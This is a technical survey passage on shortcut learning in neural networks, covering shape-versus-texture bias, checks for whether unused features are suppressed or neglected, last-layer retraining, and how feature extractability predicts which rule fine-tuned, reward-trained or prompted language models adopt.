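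Because shape bias is a ratio, it can also rise when a network uses neither cue more. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. In Hermann, Chen and Kornblith's results, a ResNet-50 trained to tell how far an image had been rotated had a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary training. Its answers matched the shape hardly more often (14.2% against 13.5%) but matched the texture much less often (29.8% against 48.2%). The distortions in the earlier table, by contrast, more than tripled the share of answers that matched the shape, so they did increase the use of shape.

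Kim and colleagues built a replacement test with 6,000 images from 20 categories, half of them easiest to recognise by shape and half by texture. It scores sensitivity to each cue separately, over the full set of labels. Convolutional networks recognised 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures. This test better measures what a network can recognise, but its shapes and textures come from different categories, so they may also differ in how predictive they are in ImageNet.

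### Vision-language models

A vision-language model connects an image encoder to a language model so it can answer questions about a picture. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave the original cue-conflict images to a range of these models. When the models chose from a list of categories, their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, compared with 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 96% for people.

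Much of the increase probably comes from the image encoder. CLIP ViT-L/14, the encoder in many of the models, had a shape bias of about 60% by itself. Of 11 models compared with their own encoders, only four differed significantly in shape bias. Two were more biased toward shape, by 4.2 and 7.4 percentage points, and two were less biased, by 3.9 and 9.5.

In Gavrikov and colleagues' experiments, changing the prompt also moved one vision-language model's shape bias between 49% and 72%, with little effect on its accuracy. The encoder's output must therefore have contained both shape and texture cues. Predicting which cue a vision-language model will use would require considering the prompt as well as the training data.

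Training with language has a similar effect on networks that only classify images. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) used a cue-conflict version of TinyImageNet. Standard encoders relied mainly on texture, while those trained with language guidance shifted markedly toward shape. CLIP was also the network closest to people in Burgert and colleagues' suppression tests. Captions may make shape more predictive of what the network must match, but CLIP also trained on far more images than ImageNet contains, so these results do not isolate the cause.

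In 2026, the preference is therefore strong in convolutional networks trained on ImageNet with the standard recipe, and much weaker in vision transformers and models trained with captions. Gavrikov and colleagues' percentages are a poor guide to current commercial systems because the models they tested include GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which are several generations old.

### What availability explains here

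Availability best explains why the measured preference changes with the amount of texture in the test image. All of the networks Tartaglini and colleagues tested were sensitive to that amount, and Burgert and colleagues identified it as one of the faults in the original test. Availability may also explain why standard training leads convolutional networks to depend on small patches when larger shapes would predict about as well, but predictivity and random cropping could produce much of the same preference. Availability does not explain why a ResNet-50 can have a shape bias of 20% or 62% depending on its training images, unless someone shows that those images changed how easy texture was to extract without changing how well it predicted the label.

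Burgert and colleagues' results on other kinds of image are ambiguous in the same way. With the same ResNet-50 and basic training, networks for aerial and satellite images depended most on texture, and networks for medical images on colour. Predictivity is a natural explanation for the texture result, because fields and housing estates are partly defined by their texture. But a field can also fill the whole frame, which makes its texture more available.

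An experiment to separate the two would set both properties in the training images:

1. Generate objects in 16 shapes and 16 textures. Let the shape match the label 90% of the time, and vary how often the texture does, with independent errors.
2. For each setting, show the texture on a small part of the object, on the whole object or across the whole picture. Keep the outline equally visible in all three versions.
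3. Train the same network from scratch on each version, without random cropping. Also train it on each cue alone, to check that it can recognise both equally well in every version.
4. Test it on new images in which shape and texture point to different labels, and find the texture predictivity at which it begins to follow texture in most of them.

The optimal classifier uses shape until the texture is right more than 90% of the time, however much of the picture the texture covers. If only predictivity determines which feature the network uses, the network should also switch to texture near 90% in every version. If it switches at 80% when the texture fills the picture but at 90% when the texture covers a small patch, the difference is an effect of availability.

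The same design can test the other two parts of the explanation. The experimenter would vary repetition by changing how many times the pattern repeats within a fixed textured area. They would vary how locally the texture can be recognized by comparing patterns that a network can identify from a 9-pixel patch with patterns that need a much larger one. Repeating the experiments with random crops would show how far cropping moves the switching point, although some of that movement would come from cropped outlines being less predictive.

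## Checking whether an unused feature was lost or only ignored

A network that labels a cat with elephant skin as an elephant may have lost the information about the cat's outline, or it may still have that information and give it little weight. Its answers look the same in either case. Training suppresses a feature if it weakens or removes the feature in the network's internal representation. A network neglects a feature if the feature can still be read from the representation but does not affect the decision.

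The repair depends on which of these has happened. A classifier's last layer scores each label with a weighted sum of the activations it receives. If the network neglects a feature, new weights in this layer can make the classifier use it. For a ResNet-50 with two labels, that means fitting about 4,000 weights and leaving more than 20 million others unchanged. If training has suppressed the feature, the activations carry little or no information about it, and the developer must retrain earlier layers as well.

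A network may also never have learned the feature, as in some of the parity experiments. The developer must then train the earlier layers too.

### Four checks, in order

1. Probe the network before training. The researcher trains a linear probe to read the feature from the same architecture with random weights, or from the pretrained network if the developer is going to fine-tune one. If the probe does well and a later probe does badly, training weakened the feature. If the first probe is at chance, the network had to build the feature, and a later failure is no evidence of suppression.
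2. Probe the same layers after training. The probing examples must show the core feature and the shortcut in unrelated combinations, or the probe can score well by reading the shortcut. High accuracy shows that the feature is present in the representation, but not that the network uses it.
3. Retrain only the last layer. The researcher freezes the other layers and fits a new last layer to examples in which every combination of label and shortcut is equally common. If accuracy on the conflicting combinations rises to the level of a network trained without the shortcut, the original network had neglected the core feature. Any remaining gap is a rough estimate of what is missing from the representation.
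4. Intervene on the activations. The researcher shifts them along the direction that encodes the feature and records whether the network's answer changes. This is the only check that tests use directly. If a probe reads the feature well but shifting it leaves the answer the same, the network neglects it. A shift of equal size in a random direction serves as a control, because any large enough change can disturb a network.

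The second and third checks are the same when the core feature determines the label and the probe reads the last layer's inputs. The first three checks can be combined as follows.

| Probe before training | Probe after training | New last layer on balanced data | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Restores accuracy | Neglected |
| Good | Worse | Restores part of it | Partly suppressed |
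| Poor | Good | Restores accuracy | Learned in training, then neglected |
| Poor | Poor | Little effect | Never learned |

Many networks don't fit any of these rows exactly. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* reports that a network that depends on a shortcut may learn a rule that mixes shortcut and core features, so the researchers had to work out the rule by inspecting the network's predictions.

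### Decodability before and after training

Hermann and Lampinen ran the first two checks on AlexNet and ResNet-50, using their images of coloured, textured shapes. In one experiment the three features varied independently, and each network learned to classify one of them from 3,430 images. Training made the target feature easier to decode and the other two harder. Probes still decoded those two with accuracy above the 14.3% expected by chance, so training had only partly suppressed the irrelevant features.

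Training can also weaken features that predict the label. When colour and shape both determined the label, shape was less decodable after training than before in two of the three AlexNet layers that Hermann and Lampinen probed. When shape and texture both determined the label, texture became less decodable at the last convolutional layer. Either feature was enough to fit the labels, and training weakened the one that had been harder to decode at the start.

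In a third experiment, one feature always determined the label, while a second matched the label between 10% and 90% of the time. Training made the second feature less decodable by about the same amount at almost every level, and slightly more decodable only at 90%. So when a perfect cue is available, a cue that is right 70% of the time may fade from the representation as much as an irrelevant one.

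With bit strings, by contrast, probes on the last hidden layer decoded the easy, linear feature fairly well even when it did not predict the label. They decoded the hard, parity-type feature reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better. Yet probes could recover a single input bit with about 80% accuracy, whichever feature it belonged to and even when that feature was useless. The network had kept much of the information needed to compute the hard feature but had not combined it. Hermann and Lampinen call this suppression, but the hard feature was less decodable than the easy one even before training, so the network may never have built it.

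### Last-layer retraining as a diagnostic

Kirichenko and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion with the third check. They trained networks normally, then fitted a new last layer to a small balanced set. The table gives accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut where the network is least accurate. The last column is for Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO, which trains every layer with extra weight on the combinations the network handles worst.

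| Data set | Core feature and shortcut | Ordinary training | New last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Bird; background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | Hair colour; gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | Relation between two sentences; negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | Toxicity; mention of a demographic group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

If ordinary training had suppressed the core features, group DRO should have beaten the new last layer by a wide margin. Its largest lead was 3 points, on MultiNLI. The comparison somewhat favours the new last layer, because it learned from validation data that group DRO used only for tuning. Even so, most of the original networks' failures on these benchmarks seem to come from not using core features they had learned.

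All four benchmarks started from pretrained networks. To test whether an unused feature survives without pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues used the paired images of Shah and colleagues, with the handwritten digit at the top as the shortcut. The bottom half, which always determined the label, showed another digit, an item of clothing, or a car or truck. When the top digit matched the label in every training image, a ResNet-20 scored 0% on the worst combination of halves. A new last layer still recovered the bottom half with high accuracy if it showed digits or clothing, but not if it showed cars or trucks, the hardest pictures. When the top digit matched the label in only 99% or 95% of the training images, a new last layer recovered the bottom half of all three kinds almost as well as a network trained on that half alone.

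Shah and colleagues had looked only at the networks' answers. In two of these three data sets, the harder feature could still be decoded from the networks even when the shortcut predicted the label perfectly.

The same check partly answers the question about texture and shape. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on the painted version of ImageNet. The shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, about a fifth of the way to the 81.4% that comes from training every layer on the painted images. The original network ignored some shape information it had learned, but most of the difference between the two networks lies in the earlier layers.

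A researcher who retrains the last layer on an unbalanced held-out sample and sees no gain has learned little about whether the network suppressed the feature. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) studied why retraining sometimes helps even when the developer has not balanced the shortcut. They found no improvement over ordinary training when the held-out examples had the same mix of label and shortcut combinations as the training set. The gains came from a better mix, and two methods that seemed to work without balancing in fact balanced the combinations indirectly. One made the labels equally common, and the other gave more weight to examples that the original network classified poorly.

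A positive result can mislead too. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to photographs of skin lesions. In the training set, 46% of the benign lesions had a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby, and no malignant lesion did. To balance the data, they added patches to the images of malignant lesions.

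| Test images | Ordinary training | New last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions but lowered it on benign ones without patches. For both kinds of lesion, the retrained network was also more accurate on images with patches than on those without. This may be because the added patches look different from the real ones, in which case the balancing itself would have created a new shortcut.

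Le and colleagues then looked at which parts of the image activated units in the second-to-last layer. Some units responded to the lesion and others to the patch. A third group responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. The last layer can only scale a unit's whole output, so it cannot keep the lesion signal from these units and discard the patch signal. These observations come from a few example images and from activation maps, whose accuracy Le and colleagues question.

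### Splitting the error between the last layer and the rest

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much of the damage a last layer can undo. They fine-tuned one network on clean images, in which the shortcut was unrelated to the label, and another on images in which it almost always matched. They also trained a last layer on clean images on top of the second network's other layers. Each network's error on clean test images then gives the split:

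E_shortcut − E_clean = (E_shortcut − E_mixed) + (E_mixed − E_clean)

E_shortcut is the error of the network trained with the shortcut, E_clean is the error of the clean network, and E_mixed is the error of the shortcut-trained network with the clean-trained last layer. The first bracket is the error that a better last layer removes, which corresponds to neglect. The second is the error that remains because of the earlier layers, which corresponds to suppression. Tsoy and Konstantinov call both "forgetting" and distinguish them by layer.

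The table shows Waterbirds networks fine-tuned from ImageNet weights. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Network | Error, clean training | Error, shortcut training | Share of extra error removed by a clean last layer | Extra error left, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti (a vision transformer) | 2.0% | 19.9% | 68.6% | 5.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.1% | 18.2% | 67.0% | 5.3 |
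| VGG-11 | 2.5% | 25.3% | 67.3% | 7.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.8% | 10.9% | 79.8% | 2.0 |

Training the last layer on a full set of clean images removed between 67% and 88% of the extra error on Waterbirds, CelebA and a set of photographs with digit watermarks. In every case, most of the extra error therefore came from the last layer ignoring features the network had learned, but the part due to lost features was not negligible. The small balanced set a developer usually has would probably recover less.

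Making the shortcut more reliable increased both parts of the error. On the watermarked photographs, Tsoy and Konstantinov raised the probability of inserting the shortcut from 15/16 to 127/128. For DeiT-Ti, the error that a clean last layer could remove rose from about 3.3 to 11.4 points, and the error that it could not remove rose from about 1.9 to 2.7.

Retraining the last layer can remove most of the extra error even if that layer did not cause it. Tsoy and Konstantinov also trained a last layer on shortcut images on top of layers trained on clean ones. On Waterbirds and the watermarked photographs, it made almost no extra errors. It made many only when the earlier layers had also been trained on shortcut images, which suggests that those layers had made the shortcut easier for the last layer to use. On CelebA, the last layer accounted for up to 17.5% of the extra error.

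### Features that a network uses but represents weakly

A feature can look suppressed even when the network uses it perfectly well. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) gave each feature its own output so that the features would not compete. A four-layer fully connected network received 32 bits and had to report both the value of one bit, an easy feature, and whether the sum of four others was odd, a hard one. It learned both perfectly. They then predicted the activations from each feature, the reverse of what a probe does, and measured how much of the variation in the activations each feature accounted for.

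The easy feature accounted for far more of the variance than the hard one. Its share kept growing long after the network had learned it, and grew fastest while the network was learning the hard feature. A made-up example with two units shows how this can happen without any loss of accuracy. Suppose one unit is +1.5 or −1.5 depending on the easy feature, and the other is +0.5 or −0.5 depending on the hard feature. A probe reads both features perfectly, but the easy one accounts for 2.25 of the total variance of 2.5, or 90%.

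Lampinen and colleagues confirmed with the fourth check that the network used both features. They took the difference between the activations predicted with and without a feature, then shifted the activations by positive or negative multiples of that difference. Shifts along the easy feature's direction reversed every answer about the easy feature and none about the hard one. Shifts along the hard feature's direction did the opposite, unless they were extremely large. Reversing answers about the hard feature took smaller shifts, as in the example, where reversing the second unit takes a shift of 1 and reversing the first takes 3.

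Learning order explains only part of the imbalance, since training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The rest seems to come from the number of ways to compute a hard feature. A network can detect that exactly one of two bits is 1 by checking for "either but not both", or by checking for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". These methods produce different patterns of activations, whereas all the natural ways to encode a single bit are equivalent up to a linear transformation, as *Representation biases* (2025) points out. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of that feature's four input bits, the gap disappeared.

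This explains an odd result from Hermann and Lampinen. They compared networks by representational similarity analysis, which measures how much a network's activations differ between each pair of inputs, then correlates these differences with another network's. Networks trained to report both the easy and the hard bit-string feature closely resembled networks trained on the easy feature alone. In the two-unit example, the squared distance between two inputs is 9 if only the easy feature differs, 1 if only the hard one does, 10 if both do and 0 if neither does. If the four cases are equally common, these distances correlate at 0.99 with those of a network that represents only the easy feature, and at 0.11 with those of one that represents only the hard feature.

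The method can therefore make a network seem to have dropped a feature that it computes without error. In the tests of Lampinen and colleagues, two networks that both computed whether a sum was odd or even could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only simple features. Other tools that favour high-variance directions have the same weakness. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two strongest components of a network's activations, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four components to do better than chance on the hard one. They expect sparse autoencoders, which interpretability researchers use to split activations into readable features, to have a similar bias, because these are trained to minimise squared error when reconstructing the activations.

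A feature's weak representation still matters when someone reuses the network. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the network's activations, using labels that both features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. So a new last layer can repeat the original preference if its training data do not include examples where the two features disagree.

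The direction of the bias varied with the architecture and the number of objects in each image. Convolutional networks without residual connections (which let a layer's input bypass it) represented colour most strongly. ResNets, which have these connections, favoured shape, although they still learned colour fastest. With three objects in each image, both kinds of network favoured colour and texture over shape.

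### Shortcuts that become easier to read after debiasing

Probes can mislead in the opposite direction when the feature is the shortcut. Mendelson and Belinkov found that training a model to avoid a shortcut usually made the shortcut more extractable from its activations. Their debiasing methods train a weak model to capture the shortcut and use its predictions to adjust the main model's training. One of them multiplies the loss on each example by (1 − *p*)^γ, where *p* is the probability that the weak model gives to the correct label. With γ at 2, the loss is multiplied by 0.01 when *p* is 0.9 and by 0.49 when *p* is 0.3. Raising γ from 1 to 4 made the word-overlap shortcut steadily more extractable.

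They compared extractability with robustness for three shortcuts: word overlap, a second sentence that appears word for word within the first, and negation words. The correlation was positive in six of the seven pairings of shortcut and data set, ranging from 0.29 to 0.76, and was −0.26 in the other. Each correlation comes from only six to eight models, so the smaller ones are weak evidence. There were also exceptions within data sets, such as two methods that made the model more robust to word overlap on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, without making overlap more extractable than ordinary fine-tuning did.

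A plausible explanation is that a model must detect word overlap to correct for it. Whatever the cause, debiasing may have worked even if a probe can easily decode the shortcut. Intervening on the shortcut's direction would test whether the model's answers still depend on the shortcut.

Fine-tuning weakened features that the task did not obviously need. Mendelson and Belinkov probed BERT for nine linguistic properties, and eight became harder to extract after it was fine-tuned to judge sentence pairs. One was whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Its compression, a measure of how easily a property can be extracted, fell from 2.41 in the pretrained model to 1.61, not far above the 1.39 of a model with random weights.

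### Why the findings differ

The two groups disagree partly because they used different baselines. Hermann and Lampinen compared a trained network with its untrained version, while Kirichenko and colleagues compared a trained network's accuracy with the best accuracy the core feature allowed. A feature can be less decodable than it was before training and still be decodable enough to classify well.

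The strength of the correlation explains more. When a shortcut is right in every training example, the core feature cannot reduce the remaining errors, and both groups found cases where it was lost. One exception in a hundred was enough to preserve even the distinction between cars and trucks, but exceptions did not preserve the parity in the bit strings. If the two bit-string features err independently and are right 80% and 90% of the time, they disagree on about a quarter of the 256 training strings. The network had plenty of evidence against the easy feature but would have had to learn to compute the harder one, whereas shape and texture can already be partly decoded from an untrained image network.

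Pretraining helps for the same reason, by supplying features that a small data set could not teach, but the swapped words show that it does not always work.

Whether a feature can be recovered also depends on the layer. In Hermann and Lampinen's AlexNet, features the task did not need were most decodable at the last convolutional layer and less decodable in each later layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov found a similar pattern in Waterbirds. The block just before the last layer accounted for 17% to 30% of the extra error, and all the earlier blocks together for 3% to 9%. If a new last layer fails to recover a feature, the feature may still be decodable one block earlier, so a researcher can probe there and retrain from that block.

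Whether a network learns the core feature may depend on how noisy that feature is. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022) argue in *Freeze then Train*, from theory and experiments, that networks learn core features well only when the noise that no model can fit is smaller for the core feature than for the shortcut. In Waterbirds and the paired images, the core feature always determines the label, so networks are more likely to retain it. Results on these benchmarks may not carry over to harder cases, such as a diagnosis that doctors disagree about.

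Training length is the least settled of these conditions. Hill and colleagues had suspected neural collapse, in which the activations of all training examples with the same label shrink towards a single point, erasing differences within a class such as those between birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds. They found no strong sign of it at the usual training length on the four benchmarks in the retraining table, but it might appear later. In one case, Lampinen and colleagues found that the easy feature dominated earlier in training but the hard feature ended up slightly stronger. That network was trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which switches off random units during training. Repeating the probes at several points in training would show whether a neglected feature is stable or fading.

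## Predicting which rule a pretrained language model adopts after fine-tuning

A pretrained language model encodes many features of a sentence before fine-tuning. Probes read grammatical structure from such models with high accuracy, but after fine-tuning the same models often follow surface cues, as BERT did with word overlap. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that which feature a fine-tuned model uses depends on how easily the model can extract each feature after pretraining and how much evidence against the shortcut the fine-tuning data contain.

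In 2019, McCoy and colleagues found that BERT, after fine-tuning on a large set of sentence pairs called MultiNLI, judged that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the sentences share all their words. In the training data, 90% of the pairs with this kind of overlap were labeled "entailment", but the other 10% were counterexamples. BERT also had the information to do better, since probes can recover who did what to whom from its activations more than 90% of the time.

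### Relative extractability and evidence

Lovering and colleagues reduced the problem to one core feature, which always determines the label, and one shortcut. Half of the initial training examples contained both features and had the label 1. The other half contained neither and had the label 0. The researchers then replaced some of these examples with exceptions, which contained only the shortcut and had the label 0. If the exception rate is 5%, the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.95, while the core feature's predictivity stays at 1. The optimal classifier ignores the shortcut if there are any exceptions. The data never included examples with the core feature alone.

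They measured extractability by online codelength and defined relative extractability as the shortcut's codelength divided by the core feature's. A ratio above 1 means the core feature is easier to extract. Unlike an ordinary probe, theirs adjusts all the model's weights, so the codelength measures how easily fine-tuning can teach the model to detect a feature.

The first test used 200,000 sequences of ten numbers and a small LSTM with no pretraining. The shortcut was the presence of the number 2.

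| Core feature | Core codelength (thousand bits) | Shortcut codelength (thousand bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The number 1 appears | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| The sequence begins with a repeated number | 175.74 | 0.42 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are the same | 242.20 | 0.37 |
| The first and last numbers are the same | 397.64 | 0.37 |

When the core feature was the presence of the number 1, the network classified every exception correctly once exceptions made up 0.1% of the data, or 200 sequences. When the core feature was a match between the first and last numbers, the network misclassified exceptions even when they made up a large part of the data.

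These two cases are too far apart to show a gradual relationship. Sending 200,000 two-valued labels without a network takes only 200,000 bits, so a codelength of 397,640 bits means that for much of the data the network's predictions were worse than giving both labels equal probability. Lovering and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the small early blocks. The errors may therefore reflect a failure to learn this core feature rather than a preference for the shortcut.

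### Twenty pairs of features in English

The main experiments used sentences generated from simple grammars, and the models had to judge whether each sentence was grammatical. The core features came from three rules of English: verbs agree with their subjects, words such as "ever" need a negative or similar context, and a verb can lack its object only in certain constructions. The shortcuts included particular words, sentence length, tense and whether a noun was singular. In one pairing, the core feature was agreement and the shortcut was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" makes the sentence an exception, because the verb no longer agrees with "teachers" but still follows the singular "lawyer".

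Lovering and colleagues built 20 such pairings and fine-tuned the pretrained models BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences each. They also trained an LSTM initialized with GloVe, a set of pretrained word vectors. They tried exception rates of 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, with three random seeds. For each pairing, they recorded the lowest exception rate at which the model's F-score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, exceeded 0.99.

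The table gives the Spearman correlation between each of three measures of extractability and the exception rate each pairing needed. This correlation compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1.

| Model | Ratio of codelengths | Shortcut codelength alone | Core codelength alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.71 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 | 0.14 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.27 | 0.48 |
| GloVe LSTM | −0.58 | −0.49 | 0.36 |
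| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.08 |

The negative correlations in the ratio column mean that models needed fewer exceptions when the core feature was relatively easy to extract. When the core feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, models tended to use it even with no exceptions in the training data, where both features fit perfectly. For RoBERTa, the shortcut's codelength alone predicted about as well as the ratio. In these pairings, how easy the shortcut was to extract was often a better predictor than how hard the core feature was to extract.

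BERT and T5 both exceeded 99% accuracy on all 20 core features when there was no competing shortcut, so an inability to learn the core feature cannot explain their results. The GloVe LSTM exceeded 99% on only 11.

The strength of the correlation depends on the measures used. In a summary on the first author's website, Lovering and colleagues correlate the same ratio with average test F-score instead of the exception rate needed, and find a correlation of 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.14 for the GloVe LSTM. When they replaced codelength with a related measure, the area under the validation loss curve, the correlation with the exception rate became stronger for T5 (−0.81) and weaker for BERT (−0.64). The small differences between models in the table are therefore not good evidence that the method works better for one model than another.

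The same ratio also corresponds to different exception rates in different models. T5 generally needed more exceptions than the others, possibly because it was pretrained to answer in text but the researchers gave it a new classification layer.

### How much evidence an easier shortcut can withstand

The compression account of Marty and colleagues compares the bits a rule saves on the labels with the bits needed to describe it, which suggests how the two predictors might combine. In the design above, the shortcut leaves more uncertainty about the labels as the exception rate rises. The table gives the bits saved by using the core feature instead, calculated for 2,000 training sentences.

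| Exception rate | Number of exceptions | Bits saved by the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 21 |
| 1% | 20 | 142 |
| 5% | 100 | 476 |
| 10% | 200 | 752 |
| 20% | 400 | 1,102 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 1,377 |

By this calculation, a model should adopt a core rule that takes 100 more bits to describe than the shortcut at an exception rate of 1%, while a rule that takes 1,000 more bits should need a rate of about 20%. The word-overlap shortcut in MultiNLI, which failed on 10% of the pairs that had it, corresponds to a rate of about 5% in this design. Each added exception saves fewer bits as the rate rises. Going from 20% to 50% adds 600 exceptions but saves only 275 more bits.

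This account implies that the difference between the two codelengths should matter, not their ratio. Lovering and colleagues tested both, and the difference did slightly better for BERT (−0.84) and T5 (−0.74). For the other models the two measures were within 0.02, so we can't tell from these data which measure is better. Codelength is only an approximation to the description length of a rule.

### How much pretraining it takes to prefer a linguistic feature

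If extractability after pretraining matters, more pretraining should change which features a model uses. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Learning Which Features Matter* by pretraining RoBERTa models from scratch on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They trained three models at each size and compared them with the published RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was trained on 30 billion words.

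Each of the 20 ambiguous tasks pairs one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. The linguistic features include whether the main verb ends in "ing" and whether the sentence contains an adjective, and the surface features include whether the sentence contains "the" and whether it is in title case. Both features always give the right label in the ambiguous training data, but they always disagree in the test data. The score runs from −1, for a model that always follows the surface feature, to 1, for a model that always follows the linguistic one.

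Before these tests, they checked that each model could learn each feature by itself. Most models were close to perfect on most features, even after only 1 million words of pretraining. But models pretrained on less than 100 million words did poorly on adjectives and on a construction that distinguishes "eager to sleep" from "likely to sleep". The test and training sentences came from different templates, so the models could not have succeeded by memorising templates.

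Models that could learn a linguistic feature did not always prefer it. In the fully ambiguous tasks, only RoBERTa-base consistently preferred the linguistic feature, and even it often followed the surface feature. Warstadt and colleagues then added a few training examples in which the features disagreed and the label followed the linguistic one.

| Words of pretraining | Exception rate at which the linguistic feature began to win |
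|---|---|
| 1 million | Transition not complete at 1% |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already partly in transition at 0% |

Models could learn some features after pretraining on 1 million words, but they needed more than 1,000 times as much text to prefer those features consistently. This gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because Warstadt and colleagues dropped some linguistic features that their own models could not learn. Only RoBERTa-base could recognise one of these, whether a sentence contains a pair of antonyms.

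The preference also depended on the surface feature. Most models ignored sentence length in favour of the linguistic feature even with no exceptions in the training data, but they strongly preferred title case to the linguistic feature. RoBERTa-base needed 10 exceptions among 10,000 examples to choose irregular past-tense verbs over title case. The models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100.

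The models trained on 1 billion and 30 billion words differ in more than the amount of text. RoBERTa-base was also trained on news and web pages, while the smaller models were trained only on Wikipedia and self-published books. Warstadt and colleagues used smaller networks for the smaller data sets to avoid overfitting. These differences could explain some of the change in preference.

Their results fit the extractability account if pretraining continues to make linguistic features easier to extract after accuracy has stopped improving. Accuracy cannot show this, just as it cannot rank two features that a probe detects perfectly. Measuring codelength at each pretraining size would test the idea directly and show whether the preference changes when the ratio of codelengths passes 1.

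### Fine-tuning with rewards

Developers also fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning, in which a reward function scores the model's responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) adapted the earlier design to this setting. They gave GPT-2 the openings of film reviews and rewarded it for continuing positively if the core feature was present and negatively if it was absent. A second model scored how positive the text was. The features were small changes to the start of the prompt.

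The table gives the codelengths in GPT-2 and the exception rate at which the model earned high rewards on prompts with the shortcut alone.

| Core feature | Shortcut | Core codelength (bits) | Shortcut codelength (bits) | Ratio | Exception rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces | Dash at the start | 907 | 171 | 0.19 | 50% |
| Rating of at least 6 out of 10 | The word "review" | 207 | 117 | 0.57 | 5% |
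| "Film" instead of "movie" | "A" at the start | 174 | 113 | 0.65 | 1% |
| Dollar sign, second if both appear | Hash sign | 127 | 169 | 1.33 | 0% |
| Dollar sign, first if both appear | Hash sign | 107 | 169 | 1.58 | 0% |
| Dash at the start | Even number of spaces | 159 | 897 | 5.64 | 0% |

The order matches what the two predictors suggest. The tasks at the top and bottom of the table are especially useful because they contain the same two features with their roles exchanged. GPT-2 used the dash when it was the core feature, even without exceptions. When the dash was the shortcut, GPT-2 stopped following it only when the exception rate reached 50%.

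That last result is weaker than it looks. At 50%, the model's reward fell sharply on prompts that contained both features, and Cruz and colleagues suggest that it had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. A model that does this earns full reward on exceptions without detecting the number of spaces. Only two other tasks needed any exceptions, and their ratios (0.57 and 0.65) differ by little more than the variation between probing runs.

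In the film-rating task, more exceptions raised the reward on prompts that contained the core feature alone, but in the other tasks they mostly did not. The training data never included such prompts, so a model could learn how to respond to each kind of prompt it had seen without learning that the core feature determines the reward.

Cruz and colleagues describe their correlations as statistically significant but give no coefficients. They also discarded runs in which the model failed on prompts with neither feature, as a developer would probably discard a model that had not improved. They obtained similar results when the task was to control the text's toxicity, and with a larger GPT-2, although they used the smaller model's codelengths for the larger one. The evidence supports extending the account to reinforcement learning in small models with obvious prompt cues, but it provides little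 evidence about the rewards companies use to train current systems, which depend on many features at once.

### Choosing a rule from examples in a prompt

A language model can also learn a task in context, from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, gave GPT-3 models 16 labelled examples that fitted two rules equally well, such as positive film reviews labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews labelled 0. They then tested the models on inputs where the rules disagreed, such as a positive restaurant review.

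Both models strongly preferred sentiment to topic, length or punctuation. On sentence-pair tasks, the base model generally preferred surface features, while the instruction-tuned model preferred the meaning the data set's designers intended. When word overlap and entailment conflicted, the base model followed overlap 69.5% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 39.2%.

Extractability might explain these preferences, but Si and colleagues note that extending the idea to in-context learning is not straightforward. The online code measures how much labelled data a model needs as training updates it, and in-context learning doesn't update the model. The prompt also changes the activations that a probe would use, so adding an instruction or renaming the labels could make a feature easier to extract. Extractability would then depend on the prompt as well as the pretrained model.

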